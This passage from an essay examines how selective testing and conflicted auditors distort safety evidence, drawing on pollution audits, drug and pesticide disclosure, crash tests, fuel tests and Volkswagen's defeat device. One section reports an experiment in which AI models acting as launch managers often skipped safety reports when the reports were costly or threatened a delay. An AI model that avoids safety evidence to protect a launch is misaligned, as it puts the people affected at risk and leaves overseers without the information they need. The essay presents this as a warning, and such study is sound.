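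The evidence about the auditors themselves is stronger. Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to put a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The new rules therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. Extra income can't explain the difference either, because a firm could have spent the money on better measurements at all of its plants. A stricter comparison that also uses the repeat readings found a difference in the same direction, but it rests on far fewer readings, and a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in eight.

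The same firm, in the same season, filed a more truthful report when the plant could neither hire nor dismiss it. This counts against trying to deal with selective testing by looking for testers of good character.

### Red bins and blue bins

The Gujarat board said it had little use for the audits it received, so the experiment could not show how well a careful reader corrects for a biased report. Degan, Li and Xie (2018) studied that question in *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment*, run at CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal. Their game simplifies the model by Di Tillio and colleagues in which a researcher chooses where to run a trial.

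Each of two bins holds fifty balls, either all red or all blue with equal chances. One player, the researcher, opens a bin in front of another player, the evaluator, who then decides whether to approve a project. An evaluator who approves gets one point for every red ball in both bins but gives up a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher gets 100 points for an approval and nothing for a refusal.

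In the honest version, the researcher knows nothing about the bins. In the selective version, the researcher secretly learns the colour of one bin before choosing which to open. The obvious strategy is to open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. With this strategy, opening a blue bin shows that both are blue. As in the model, selection makes a good result worth less. After a red bin, the project is worth 75 points on average in the honest version but only 67 in the selective one. At a price of 70, an evaluator who sees red should therefore approve the project in the honest version and refuse it in the selective one.

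Eighteen pairs of people played thirty rounds of each version. The researchers followed the obvious strategy 84% of the time, whatever the price and without needing practice. The evaluators were much less consistent. At a price of 70, they approved after 54% of red bins in the honest version, where theory predicts 100%, and after 44% in the selective version, where it predicts none. At a price of 10, they should approve after a blue bin in the honest version, where the project is still worth 25 points on average, but not in the selective version. They approved 61% of the time in the honest version and 42% in the selective one. Approval was lower in the selective version at both prices, as predicted, but with eighteen evaluators neither difference is statistically clear.

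Another eighteen evaluators played against a computer that they knew always followed the obvious strategy. Compared with the honest version, their approvals fell from 66% to 44% after a red bin at a price of 70, and from 87% to 41% after a blue bin at a price of 10. These drops are statistically clear, so people make some allowance for selection. The evaluators still approved far too often, even though they knew how the results were chosen. Some mistakes came from confusion. A project with one red bin is worth at least 50 points, so nobody should refuse it at a price of 10 or 40, yet the evaluators who faced human researchers did so about one time in ten. Everyone played the honest version first, so practice may explain part of the change between the versions.

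The price of 70 most closely matches the position of a safety regulator, who should refuse approval unless the evidence is strong. In the model, being able to select hurts researchers at this price, but in the laboratory enough evaluators kept approving that researchers gained from selection and evaluators lost. Evaluators gained at the two lower prices, largely because a blue bin was now conclusive bad news. Degan and colleagues' 2018 slides show no benefit to researchers at the lowest price, but the abstract of their 2019 working paper reports that researchers always benefited.

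### Silence and lucky escapes

According to the unravelling argument, readers who are given no test result should assume something close to the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information.

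The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. This suggests that whether a firm discloses its failed tests depends partly on how trusting it thinks its customers are.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Buyers of safety-critical equipment often don't get it either. A customer may buy a pump controller once in ten years, and an unsafe one can run for most of that time without bursting a pipe, so the customer has few chances to learn what a missing report meant.

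Even when people get feedback, they may misread it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked volunteers, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the manager about as favorably after a lucky escape as after a success, and less favorably after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier near misses took more risk.

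Many events in a test log can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose the pump controller must stop the motor within two seconds but takes 2.4, and the pipe holds anyway. An engineer could record this as a failure that did no harm, or as proof that the limit was too strict. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that many people, including people who work on spacecraft, would lean towards the more comforting interpretation even without pressure. However, the participants were judging a short written story, and a real review board would have more time and data.

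### AI models that can ask for a safety report

In a more recent experiment, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) put four AI models in the manager's place. Each was told that it was responsible for launching a system, such as an assistant for emergency triage or a fraud detector for a bank. Before deciding, the model could ask for a safety report or skip it and launch at once. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one earned nothing. Tafveez varied the price of the report, the chance that it would contain a problem, how serious the problem was and how the prompt described the evidence. Each model answered each of the resulting 900 scenarios five times.

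In a follow-up with fifty scenarios, Tafveez separated the price of the evidence from the consequences of reading it. The table shows how often each model requested the evidence.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, directly available report | 68% | 48% | 96% | 72% |
| Follow-up, free evidence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow-up, evidence costs 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
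| Follow-up, free, but any problem must be fixed and may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

Skipping an expensive report is sometimes reasonable. If there is a 10% chance of a problem that would make the launch fail, a report that reveals it saves 15 points on average, which is less than its price of 60. At a 70% chance, the report saves 105 points on average and is worth buying. But the stated chance had surprisingly little effect on the models' requests. In the main experiment, raising it from 10% to 70% increased requests by between 13 and 21 percentage points in three of the models, while Opus requested the report nearly every time at either chance. The seriousness of the possible problem had a far larger effect. The model o3 requested 15% of the reports when any problem was likely to be trivial and 89% when it was likely to be grave.

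Studies have found that people sometimes avoid information because it would oblige them to act. Tafveez looked for the same habit in AI models, and the last row of the table looks like an example in o3. However, when Tafveez kept the duty to fix any problem but dropped the words about delay or cancellation, o3 asked 86% of the time, so the threat to the launch mattered more than the duty. When getting the evidence meant losing 60 points, adding the duty even made GPT-5.5 and Opus ask more often, perhaps because it made the check look like a normal part of the procedure.

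The wording of the offer mattered most in borderline cases and usually made no difference over the full set of scenarios. Tafveez took scenarios in which a model had been less willing to look through vague "background materials" and told it instead that a named report might be in the files. This changed between 48% and 80% of the decisions to skip, depending on the model, although the new wording was often missing from the models' explanations.

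These percentages don't reliably predict what would happen before a real release. Each model made a single choice after a prompt that stated the option of asking, the points deducted for asking and the odds. In a company, the hard part may be noticing that a report is missing when nobody has mentioned one. The points were also imaginary, and a model may behave differently when a task looks less like a test. Tafveez chose the follow-up scenarios partly because they were sensitive to wording, so the rates in the last three rows don't represent such decisions in general. The experiment is more useful as a warning to companies that let AI agents run parts of a release process, because a small fee or delay may be enough to stop an agent from looking at the evidence.

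### From dye works to aircraft makers

Of these experiments, only the one in Gujarat changed the incentives of professional testers at work. It is good evidence that an auditor's dependence on its client causes false reports, at least where nobody checks them. Its numbers are unlikely to apply to a large engineering firm, because the plants each had less than about $2 million invested, the auditors competed on price, and the board rarely acted on their reports. Duflo and colleagues say the findings may not apply to other sectors, although they believe the basic conflict of interest exists wherever the audited party hires the auditor.

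The closest match in engineering is the independent laboratory that tests products for many manufacturers. A regulator could assign these laboratories by lottery and pay them from a common fund, as some proposals for evaluating AI models also suggest. An outside tester might need months to understand a complex product such as an aircraft's control system, so drawing a new laboratory every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggest longer assignments. They also note that a few large testing firms with valuable reputations may be more honest than dozens of small ones, but that recent American history gives little reason to rely on this without oversight.

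A large firm's own employees do much of its testing, and the comparison is weaker for them. No regulator can assign them by lottery, and their employer will still pay them. They also face pressures that none of these experiments varied. Nobody in Gujarat or Montreal had a launch date to meet or a customer watching the trial, and none of the players in the laboratory had a boss who could overrule them. Such pressures probably work in the same direction as a client's money, but the experiments don't measure how strong they are.

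The repeat visits would need the most changes. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, which is a good way to catch invented numbers but would not catch a badly chosen test. The college would have to choose the conditions itself to find a fault that appears only in a hot boiler room.

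## Medicines and pesticides: all trials compared with those disclosed

The repeat visits in Gujarat exposed false readings because the same chimney was measured twice. To find withheld results, an investigator instead needs a complete record of trials.

Medicines come closest to having a complete record of trials to compare with those disclosed. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application, and state in advance how it will measure and analyse the outcome. It later gives the agency the results, including the raw data. Doctors learn about the drug largely from medical journals, so researchers can compare the FDA's file with the journals and count what is missing from them. Pesticides allow a similar comparison, because companies sell the same chemical in several markets and a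 study in one regulator's file should also be in another's.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the trials in the FDA's reviews of twelve antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004 with those published in journals. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, Turner and colleagues looked for a journal article that matched its drug, doses, number of patients, duration and lead investigator. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed.

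| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) appeared successful. Of the trials in the FDA's file, 51% were successful.

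The eleven articles in the fourth column show that a company can publish a trial and still hide its result. A trial measures many things, and its plan specifies one of them as the primary outcome, which is used to judge whether the drug worked. In these eleven trials, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the primary outcome. The articles gave more prominence to a different, more favorable measure. Two mentioned the primary result further down, and nine left it out.

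Turner and colleagues also calculated how much better the drugs looked as a result. They measured effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the spread among patients. Based on the FDA's figures, the effect size was 0.31 for all 74 trials and 0.37 for the published trials alone. Based on the journals' own figures for the published trials, it was 0.41. So the omission of unpublished trials accounts for a little over half of the exaggeration, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for the rest.

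Each of the twelve antidepressants beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, including the unpublished ones. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, a later analysis of 522 published and unpublished trials, also found that every drug it covered was better than a placebo, mostly by a modest amount. The FDA had seen the failed trials before it approved the drugs, but doctors had to weigh the benefits against the side effects using the inflated figures.

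The comparison can't show whether companies never wrote up the failed trials or journals rejected the articles. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, said that a third of the trials in his journal in 2003 had negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. That suggests at least one leading journal would accept them. Medical News Today reported at the time that some companies responded that they posted results on their websites. Turner and colleagues also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared in some form. None of this explains the eleven articles that substituted a different headline result, because even if editors may prefer good news, the authors had the trial plan and knew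 its primary outcome.

### Four newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's file held 30 trials, and again half were positive. Journals accurately reported all fifteen positive trials and seven of the other fifteen (47%). For the older drugs, the follow-up counted four of 37 (11%), slightly different from the 2008 count of three of 36. Journals also exaggerated the effect size half as much for the newer drugs, by 0.05 rather than 0.10.

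Of the eight trials that journals did not report properly, six were never published at all. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared in a single article. Neither had shown a clear benefit, and pooling them under the planned analysis would not have shown one either. But the article used a different method to account for patients who had dropped out, which made the pooled result statistically significant, and it reported that result in the summary. It did not disclose that each trial had failed on its own until the fifth page of the results.

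All eight trials tested only two of the four drugs, and five of the six unpublished ones tested vilazodone. For the two drugs approved in 2013, the journals matched the FDA's file. With so few drugs, one company's publication policy can change the total substantially, so the improvement in these trials is real but is weaker evidence about the industry.

Several things may explain the improvement. Leading journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and in 2007 Congress made registering and reporting results compulsory for many trials. Companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part but accept that much of the improvement might have happened anyway.

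### Nine missing pesticide studies

The public lacked the full record of antidepressant trials that the regulator held. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, two researchers in Sweden, found cases in which a regulator's own record was incomplete.

Mie and Rudén started from a single study. In 2001 a pesticide company paid for a test of one form of the weedkiller glyphosate on pregnant rats, and the offspring showed changes in how much they moved. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) reported that the company was among those seeking renewed EU approval for glyphosate, but that the safety file they had submitted did not contain the study. EU law requires companies to submit every study they have carried out or justify leaving it out.

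Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, then looked for other cases. They focused on one expensive type of study, in which a laboratory gives a pesticide to female rats during pregnancy and nursing, then examines the brains and behaviour of the young. From lists of studies submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), they selected 35 for which the company's latest EU application was also public. Nine of the 35 (26%) were missing from the EU applications, all without a justification.

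The missing studies affected several decisions once the EU authorities obtained them. A study of the insecticide abamectin led them to lower the safe exposure limits, which ruled out or restricted some uses, for example on apples. Another contributed to the EU's 2019 decision not to renew approval of ethoprophos. A third helped to get pymetrozine classified as a suspected danger to reproduction, though the EU had already declined to renew its approval for other reasons. Mie and Rudén think that four more could change an exposure limit or a hazard classification. One of these concerns fluazinam, a fungicide that apple growers use heavily in South Tyrol in northern Italy. Researchers there tested grass from children's playgrounds in summer and found fluazinam at 12 of 24 sites near orchards and vineyards. The company's study had existed since 2005, but the authorities could not use it to judge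 whether this exposure was safe.

The figure of nine in 35 counts studies missing from the latest application, including at least one that the EU had seen before. European authorities evaluated the ethoprophos study in 2005 and noticed no effect on the behaviour of the young rats, although a review for the EPA had found an effect at every dose. Another company, AMVAC, submitted an application in 2016 that lacked this study but included the other seven studies of reproduction and development that had supported the original approval. Changes of ownership complicate other cases too. For three of the nine pesticides, the company that paid for the study was not among those applying for renewal, and Mie and Rudén could not tell whether it had failed to pass the study on or the applicants had failed to submit it.

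The nine missing pesticide studies show that companies broke a disclosure duty, or at least that the system allowed studies to go undisclosed, but they are weaker evidence that companies chose what to withhold by its result. Mie and Rudén do not compare the findings of those nine with the findings of the 26 studies that companies submitted. Turner and colleagues knew the outcome of every drug trial, so they could show that failed trials were missing far more often than successful ones. One of the nine pesticide studies, on fenamiphos, was almost entirely reassuring, yet the applicant had asked the authorities to waive any requirement for such a study instead of submitting it. A company hiding only bad news would have had no reason to leave that study out.

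Mie and Rudén say they cannot know the companies' reasons. Bayer and Syngenta between them sponsored six of the nine studies, and Mie and Rudén quote the two firms' joint assurance to the European Commission in 2016 that both operate with "the highest standards of stewardship, safety and proper practice".

Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the EU's food safety authority of a new study before or when it begins, which gives the authority its own list to check applications against. The rule does not cover older studies, which will make up most of the evidence for years. Of 318 chemical pesticides with EU approval, only four had gained it for the first time in the previous five years, and companies seldom repeat old studies for a renewal. Mie and Rudén propose that officials who inspect testing laboratories should collect their lists of past studies and compare them with the applications.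 This would reveal studies that a company has withheld from both the American and European authorities, which Mie and Rudén's own method cannot detect.

Mie and Rudén also want a penalty for withholding pesticide studies. They know of no prosecution in the EU for doing so. In the United States, the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to submit safety data on a diabetes drug, and accepted a fine of about $243 million.

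### Trials built to succeed

Even if a company listed every trial and published all the results, it could still mislead readers by designing trials that are likely to favour its product. For example, it could compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or test a chemical for harm in an animal that it hardly affects.

The fungicide fenamidone may be an example. Earlier tests had linked it to changes in brain weight in Sprague Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain, so the EPA asked Bayer to study brain development in the same strain. Bayer submitted a study in Wistar rats instead. The agency asked Bayer to repeat parts of it in Sprague Dawley rats, because a normal brain weight in Wistar rats would not have settled the question. Mie and Rudén call the choice of strain inappropriate, but the record doesn't show why Bayer made it. The case suggests that an authority can catch this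 sort of problem if it specifies the important conditions before the study begins.

A choice of dose is harder to judge, because companies have to try several doses to find one that works. Both published trials of vilazodone gave patients 40 milligrams a day, and both succeeded. Most of the doses in the five unpublished trials were lower. A company that fails at 10 or 20 milligrams and then succeeds at 40 has done ordinary dose-finding, and could argue that the two successful trials are the relevant ones. But one of the unpublished trials gave one group 40 to 60 milligrams, and the FDA judged that trial negative too.

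The measured exaggeration even depends on which doses are counted. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the difference between the journals and the FDA's file on the four newer drugs fell from 0.05 to roughly zero. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in trials, so an analysis limited to those doses leaves out many of the failures. Doctors who prescribe the approved dose may have had a fair picture of how well it works, but not of how many attempts it took to get that result.

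### When companies drop weak drugs

A high success rate in published trials can also have an innocent explanation. Companies usually test a drug in a moderate number of patients in phase II, and run the larger phase III trials only if the results are encouraging. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs in phase II, of which 300 work. If a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly favours a useless one 5% of the time, 275 trials succeed, or 28%. The companies take only these 275 drugs into phase III. Since 240 of them work, about 70% of the phase III trials will succeed, even though nobody has hidden a result.

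Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, tested this explanation on the p-values in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main public register in the United States. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the observed one if the drug does nothing, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. If researchers were nudging their p-values below this threshold, unusually many should fall just under it. Adda and colleagues found no such bunching in the register as a whole.

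However, significant results were more common in phase III than in phase II. Adda and colleagues linked each drug's trials across the two phases to measure how well phase II results predicted whether the company continued to phase III. Dropping weak drugs explained nearly all of the excess for large companies but only part of it for small ones, whose phase III results also showed a jump at the 5% significance threshold.

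This clears large companies of one suspicion, but only for the results they reported, because the analysis excludes trials with no results in the register. The pattern among small companies is what one would expect if some withheld or adjusted disappointing results. A small company may depend entirely on one drug, so pressure to do this is plausible, but the unexplained part of the pattern doesn't prove what caused it.

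The innocent explanation, that weak drugs were dropped, does not explain the results for the older antidepressants. Dropping weak drugs changes which trials take place, but Turner and colleagues compared two accounts of the same trials, all on drugs that had reached the market.

### Before and after registration

The obvious remedy is to require researchers to publicly register each trial and its primary outcome in advance. They then can't easily deny that the trial took place or claim that it was designed to test something else.

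*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered with ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

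Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, the success rate would have looked much as it did before 2000.

But because registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in this sample, anything else that changed around then could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a few possibilities. The fall was not due to more trials comparing new drugs with effective old ones, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Industry money does not explain the fall either. Companies contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would normally be expected to increase the number of good results.

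Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Also, outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials, but the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones and may have chosen questions with less certain answers.

The earlier and later trials also measured different outcomes. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can often improve without saving anyone's life. Only four of the later trials did. This difference cannot fully explain the fall in the success rate, because the rate also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from seven in 14 to one in 21.

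Registration could not have shaped the original plans of 18 of the 25 later trials, because they received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. It may still have stopped their researchers from switching outcomes at the end. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall from 57% to 8%. It probably caused some of it, given the twelve trials with a tempting alternative result, but the drop is too large to credit to registration alone.

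### Missing results in 2026

Registration also depends on people completing the entries. Under the 2007 law, those responsible for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data (Gottfried, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*, 2026). An internal FDA analysis found that 29.6% of the trials very probably covered by this requirement had no results there (dpa-AFX, *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results*, 2026).

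The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but the 29.6% doesn't show how many, because nobody outside the companies knows what the missing trials found. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) lists other causes, such as poor tracking of deadlines and slow delivery of data from hospitals. Compliance seems to be better where the regulator has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research on drugs for which the FDA had required or agreed further studies at the time of approval. Companies had completed those studies for nearly nine drugs in ten and made the great majority of the results public.

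For years, companies risked little by ignoring the general duty. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the authorities had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, wrote in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) that most of the institutions had not heard from the agency about the matter before. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and were not formal notices of noncompliance, which can lead to fines. Russo reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

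## Cars and missile defence: what happens outside the official test

A register of trials does not help when nobody ran the trial. Outsiders can often run the missing trial on a car, because anyone can buy one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did this in 2016 with one of its own crash tests.

### The other front seat

In the small-overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a crash, as when a car clips a tree. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because many cars carry no passenger. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned the top rating, "good".

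For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. They compared intrusion, which is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space around the occupant.

| Vehicle | Provisional passenger-side rating | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
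| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but much more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but much more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different, 10 inches more intrusion |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different, 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's door opened, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. IIHS thought Mazda and Subaru had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side, a difference nobody could see.

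Some of the differences had other causes. The Encore lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags, and the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could have been due to chance. Mazda pointed out that the steering column and pedals make every car lopsided, according to Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*. IIHS agrees that these parts can brace the driver's side.

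But IIHS also put the RAV4 and the CR-V through an older test on the passenger's side, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Other countries run that test on right-hand-drive cars, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide needs both sides to be strong. The RAV4 protected both front seats in that test, but only the driver's seat in the newer one, which testers ran only on the driver's side. Two vehicles are a small sample, but a steering column can't explain that pattern.

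The carmakers had fitted their product to a test that somebody else chose, so they were not testing selectively themselves. IIHS had even encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. For a buyer the effect was much the same as selective testing, because a good rating was evidence about only one seat.

IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017, using a second dummy in the passenger seat. It had found that a solution for the left side might not work on the right (The Auto Channel, *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars*, 2017). Ten of the first 13 mid-size cars earned a good rating (*10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*), whereas most models had done badly when the driver-side test was new. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side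 Small Overlap Crash Test*). The Ford Escape earned a poor one. Ford had reinforced the Escape's driver's side for the 2017 model year but not its passenger's side (The Truth About Cars, *Latest IIHS Crash Tests*, 2018).

Designing for a test can still do a lot of good. When IIHS introduced a side-impact test in 2003, about one model in five earned a good rating, and nearly all eventually did. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* credits that progress with saving lives. It also reports that 20 small SUVs, all rated good in the old test, performed very differently from one another in a harder one.

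### How to use less fuel in a laboratory

In Europe's official fuel test, the manufacturer did much of the car's preparation, whereas IIHS buys and prepares its own cars. Until 2017, a new type of car went through the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that a driver followed with the car on rollers in a laboratory. The test measured carbon dioxide (CO2), which is almost equivalent to measuring fuel use, since nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves the exhaust as CO2.

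A car on rollers meets no air resistance, so the laboratory sets the rollers to resist the wheels as much as driving on a road would. The setting comes from a coast-down, in which a driver brings the car up to speed on a track, shifts into neutral and records how quickly it slows. If the car rolls more freely on the track, the rollers are set to resist less and the car burns less fuel in the laboratory. TNO (2012), a Dutch research organisation, listed optimised wheel alignment and tyres with low rolling resistance among the ways to exploit flexibility in the rules. The laboratory also leaves the air conditioning off.

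TNO (2016) found that when independent testers followed the official procedure, CO2 emissions on the rollers were 20 grams per kilometre above the official values. The average official figure for a new car in the EU was then 118 grams. Bad traffic and impatient drivers can't explain the difference, because both sides ran the same test. The difference resembles the one between the first and repeat readings at the factories in Gujarat, though here the first tester may not have broken any rule. According to Zemo's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*, an earlier TNO study for the European Commission attributed at least a third of the official fall in CO2 to carmakers' use of flexibilities in the test rules.

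The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, spent years comparing official figures with fuel use on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including fuel cards, magazine tests and drivers' own logs. On average, cars built in 2001 emitted 8% more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and cars built in 2017 emitted 39% more. Over those years the official average fell by 51 grams per kilometre, from 170 to 119, but the estimated average on the road fell by only 19, from 182 to 163.

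Drivers who log their fuel on a website may not be typical, but a German household survey designed to represent the population gave similar results. Estimates for single years are less certain than the trend. An earlier edition of ICCT's *From laboratory to road* put the gap for 2016 at 42%, while the later one put it at 40%.

Tietge and colleagues concluded that changes in driving habits could not explain the growth in the gap. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were tuning each new design to the test. The studies they cite attribute more than a third of the gap to the roller settings and more than half to other tolerances in the laboratory. These estimates come from different methods, so they can't simply be added together.

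Pressure from regulators probably mattered too. The gap widened faster after 2007, and in 2009 the EU set mandatory CO2 limits with penalties. The gap stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had met one target and the next was years away. But by then they may also have used up the flexibility the test allowed, or become more careful after the Volkswagen scandal drew attention to their tests. Buyers were also turning away from diesels, which had larger gaps.

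### What the fuel meters recorded

In 2017, the EU began replacing the old cycle with the more realistic Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. Kühlwein (2016), in *The impact of official versus real-world road loads on CO2 emissions*, had expected the new procedure to correct many of the weaknesses in the coast-down. Since 2021, new cars have also needed a meter that records their fuel use.

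The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631 on the evolution* (2024) gave the first results. Petrol and diesel cars from 2021 emitted 21% more on the road than in the new test, about half the old gap. But the usable data covered only 7% of that year's new cars, and most of them came from a few manufacturers.

In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) used meter data on about 8 million cars. For cars with ordinary engines, including hybrids that don't plug in, they put the gap between real-world and official CO2 emissions at 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official figure in 2023.

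The official CO2 figure for a plug-in hybrid assumes that the owner drives a certain share of its distance on electricity, but owners charge their cars much less than the rules assume. The newest dataset, the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026), was published in September and covers about 9 million cars, according to the agency. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed the plug-in hybrids among them. Those registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the test, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. The road average had risen from 138 grams for cars registered in 2023, while the test average had fallen from 28.

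Regulators made the original error when they wrote this assumption, but carmakers have an interest in keeping it. A manufacturer has less need to get around a test's rules if it can influence them. T&E reports that the carmakers' trade association wants to cancel a 2027 update that would bring the assumed electric share closer to reality.

### Volkswagen

A carmaker that fits low-resistance tyres for a test is taking advantage of leeway in the rules. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, contained software that detected tests and changed how the engine worked during them. American law prohibits such a feature, known as a defeat device, unless the manufacturer discloses and justifies it.

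The case concerned nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. A diesel car can remove most of them from its exhaust, but depending on the system, this burns extra fuel, uses up a urea solution that needs refilling, or wears out parts sooner. Volkswagen could avoid much of this by having the controls work fully only while a regulator was measuring emissions.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015 describes how the software recognised a test by monitoring the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, the car runs on rollers, speeding up and slowing down in a known sequence while nobody steers. Contag and colleagues analysed the engine computer's code in *How They Did It* (2017) and found stored curves of distance against time that matched official test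 cycles. If the car's progress stayed within one of these curves, the software kept the emission controls fully on. If it strayed outside, as it soon would in traffic, the software switched to a setting that let far more nitrogen oxides through.

Volkswagen's cheating could be exposed only by measuring a car's exhaust on the road, because the cars passed the official emissions test whoever ran it. TNO, by contrast, could find the slack in the CO2 figures by preparing a car differently and running the same official cycle.

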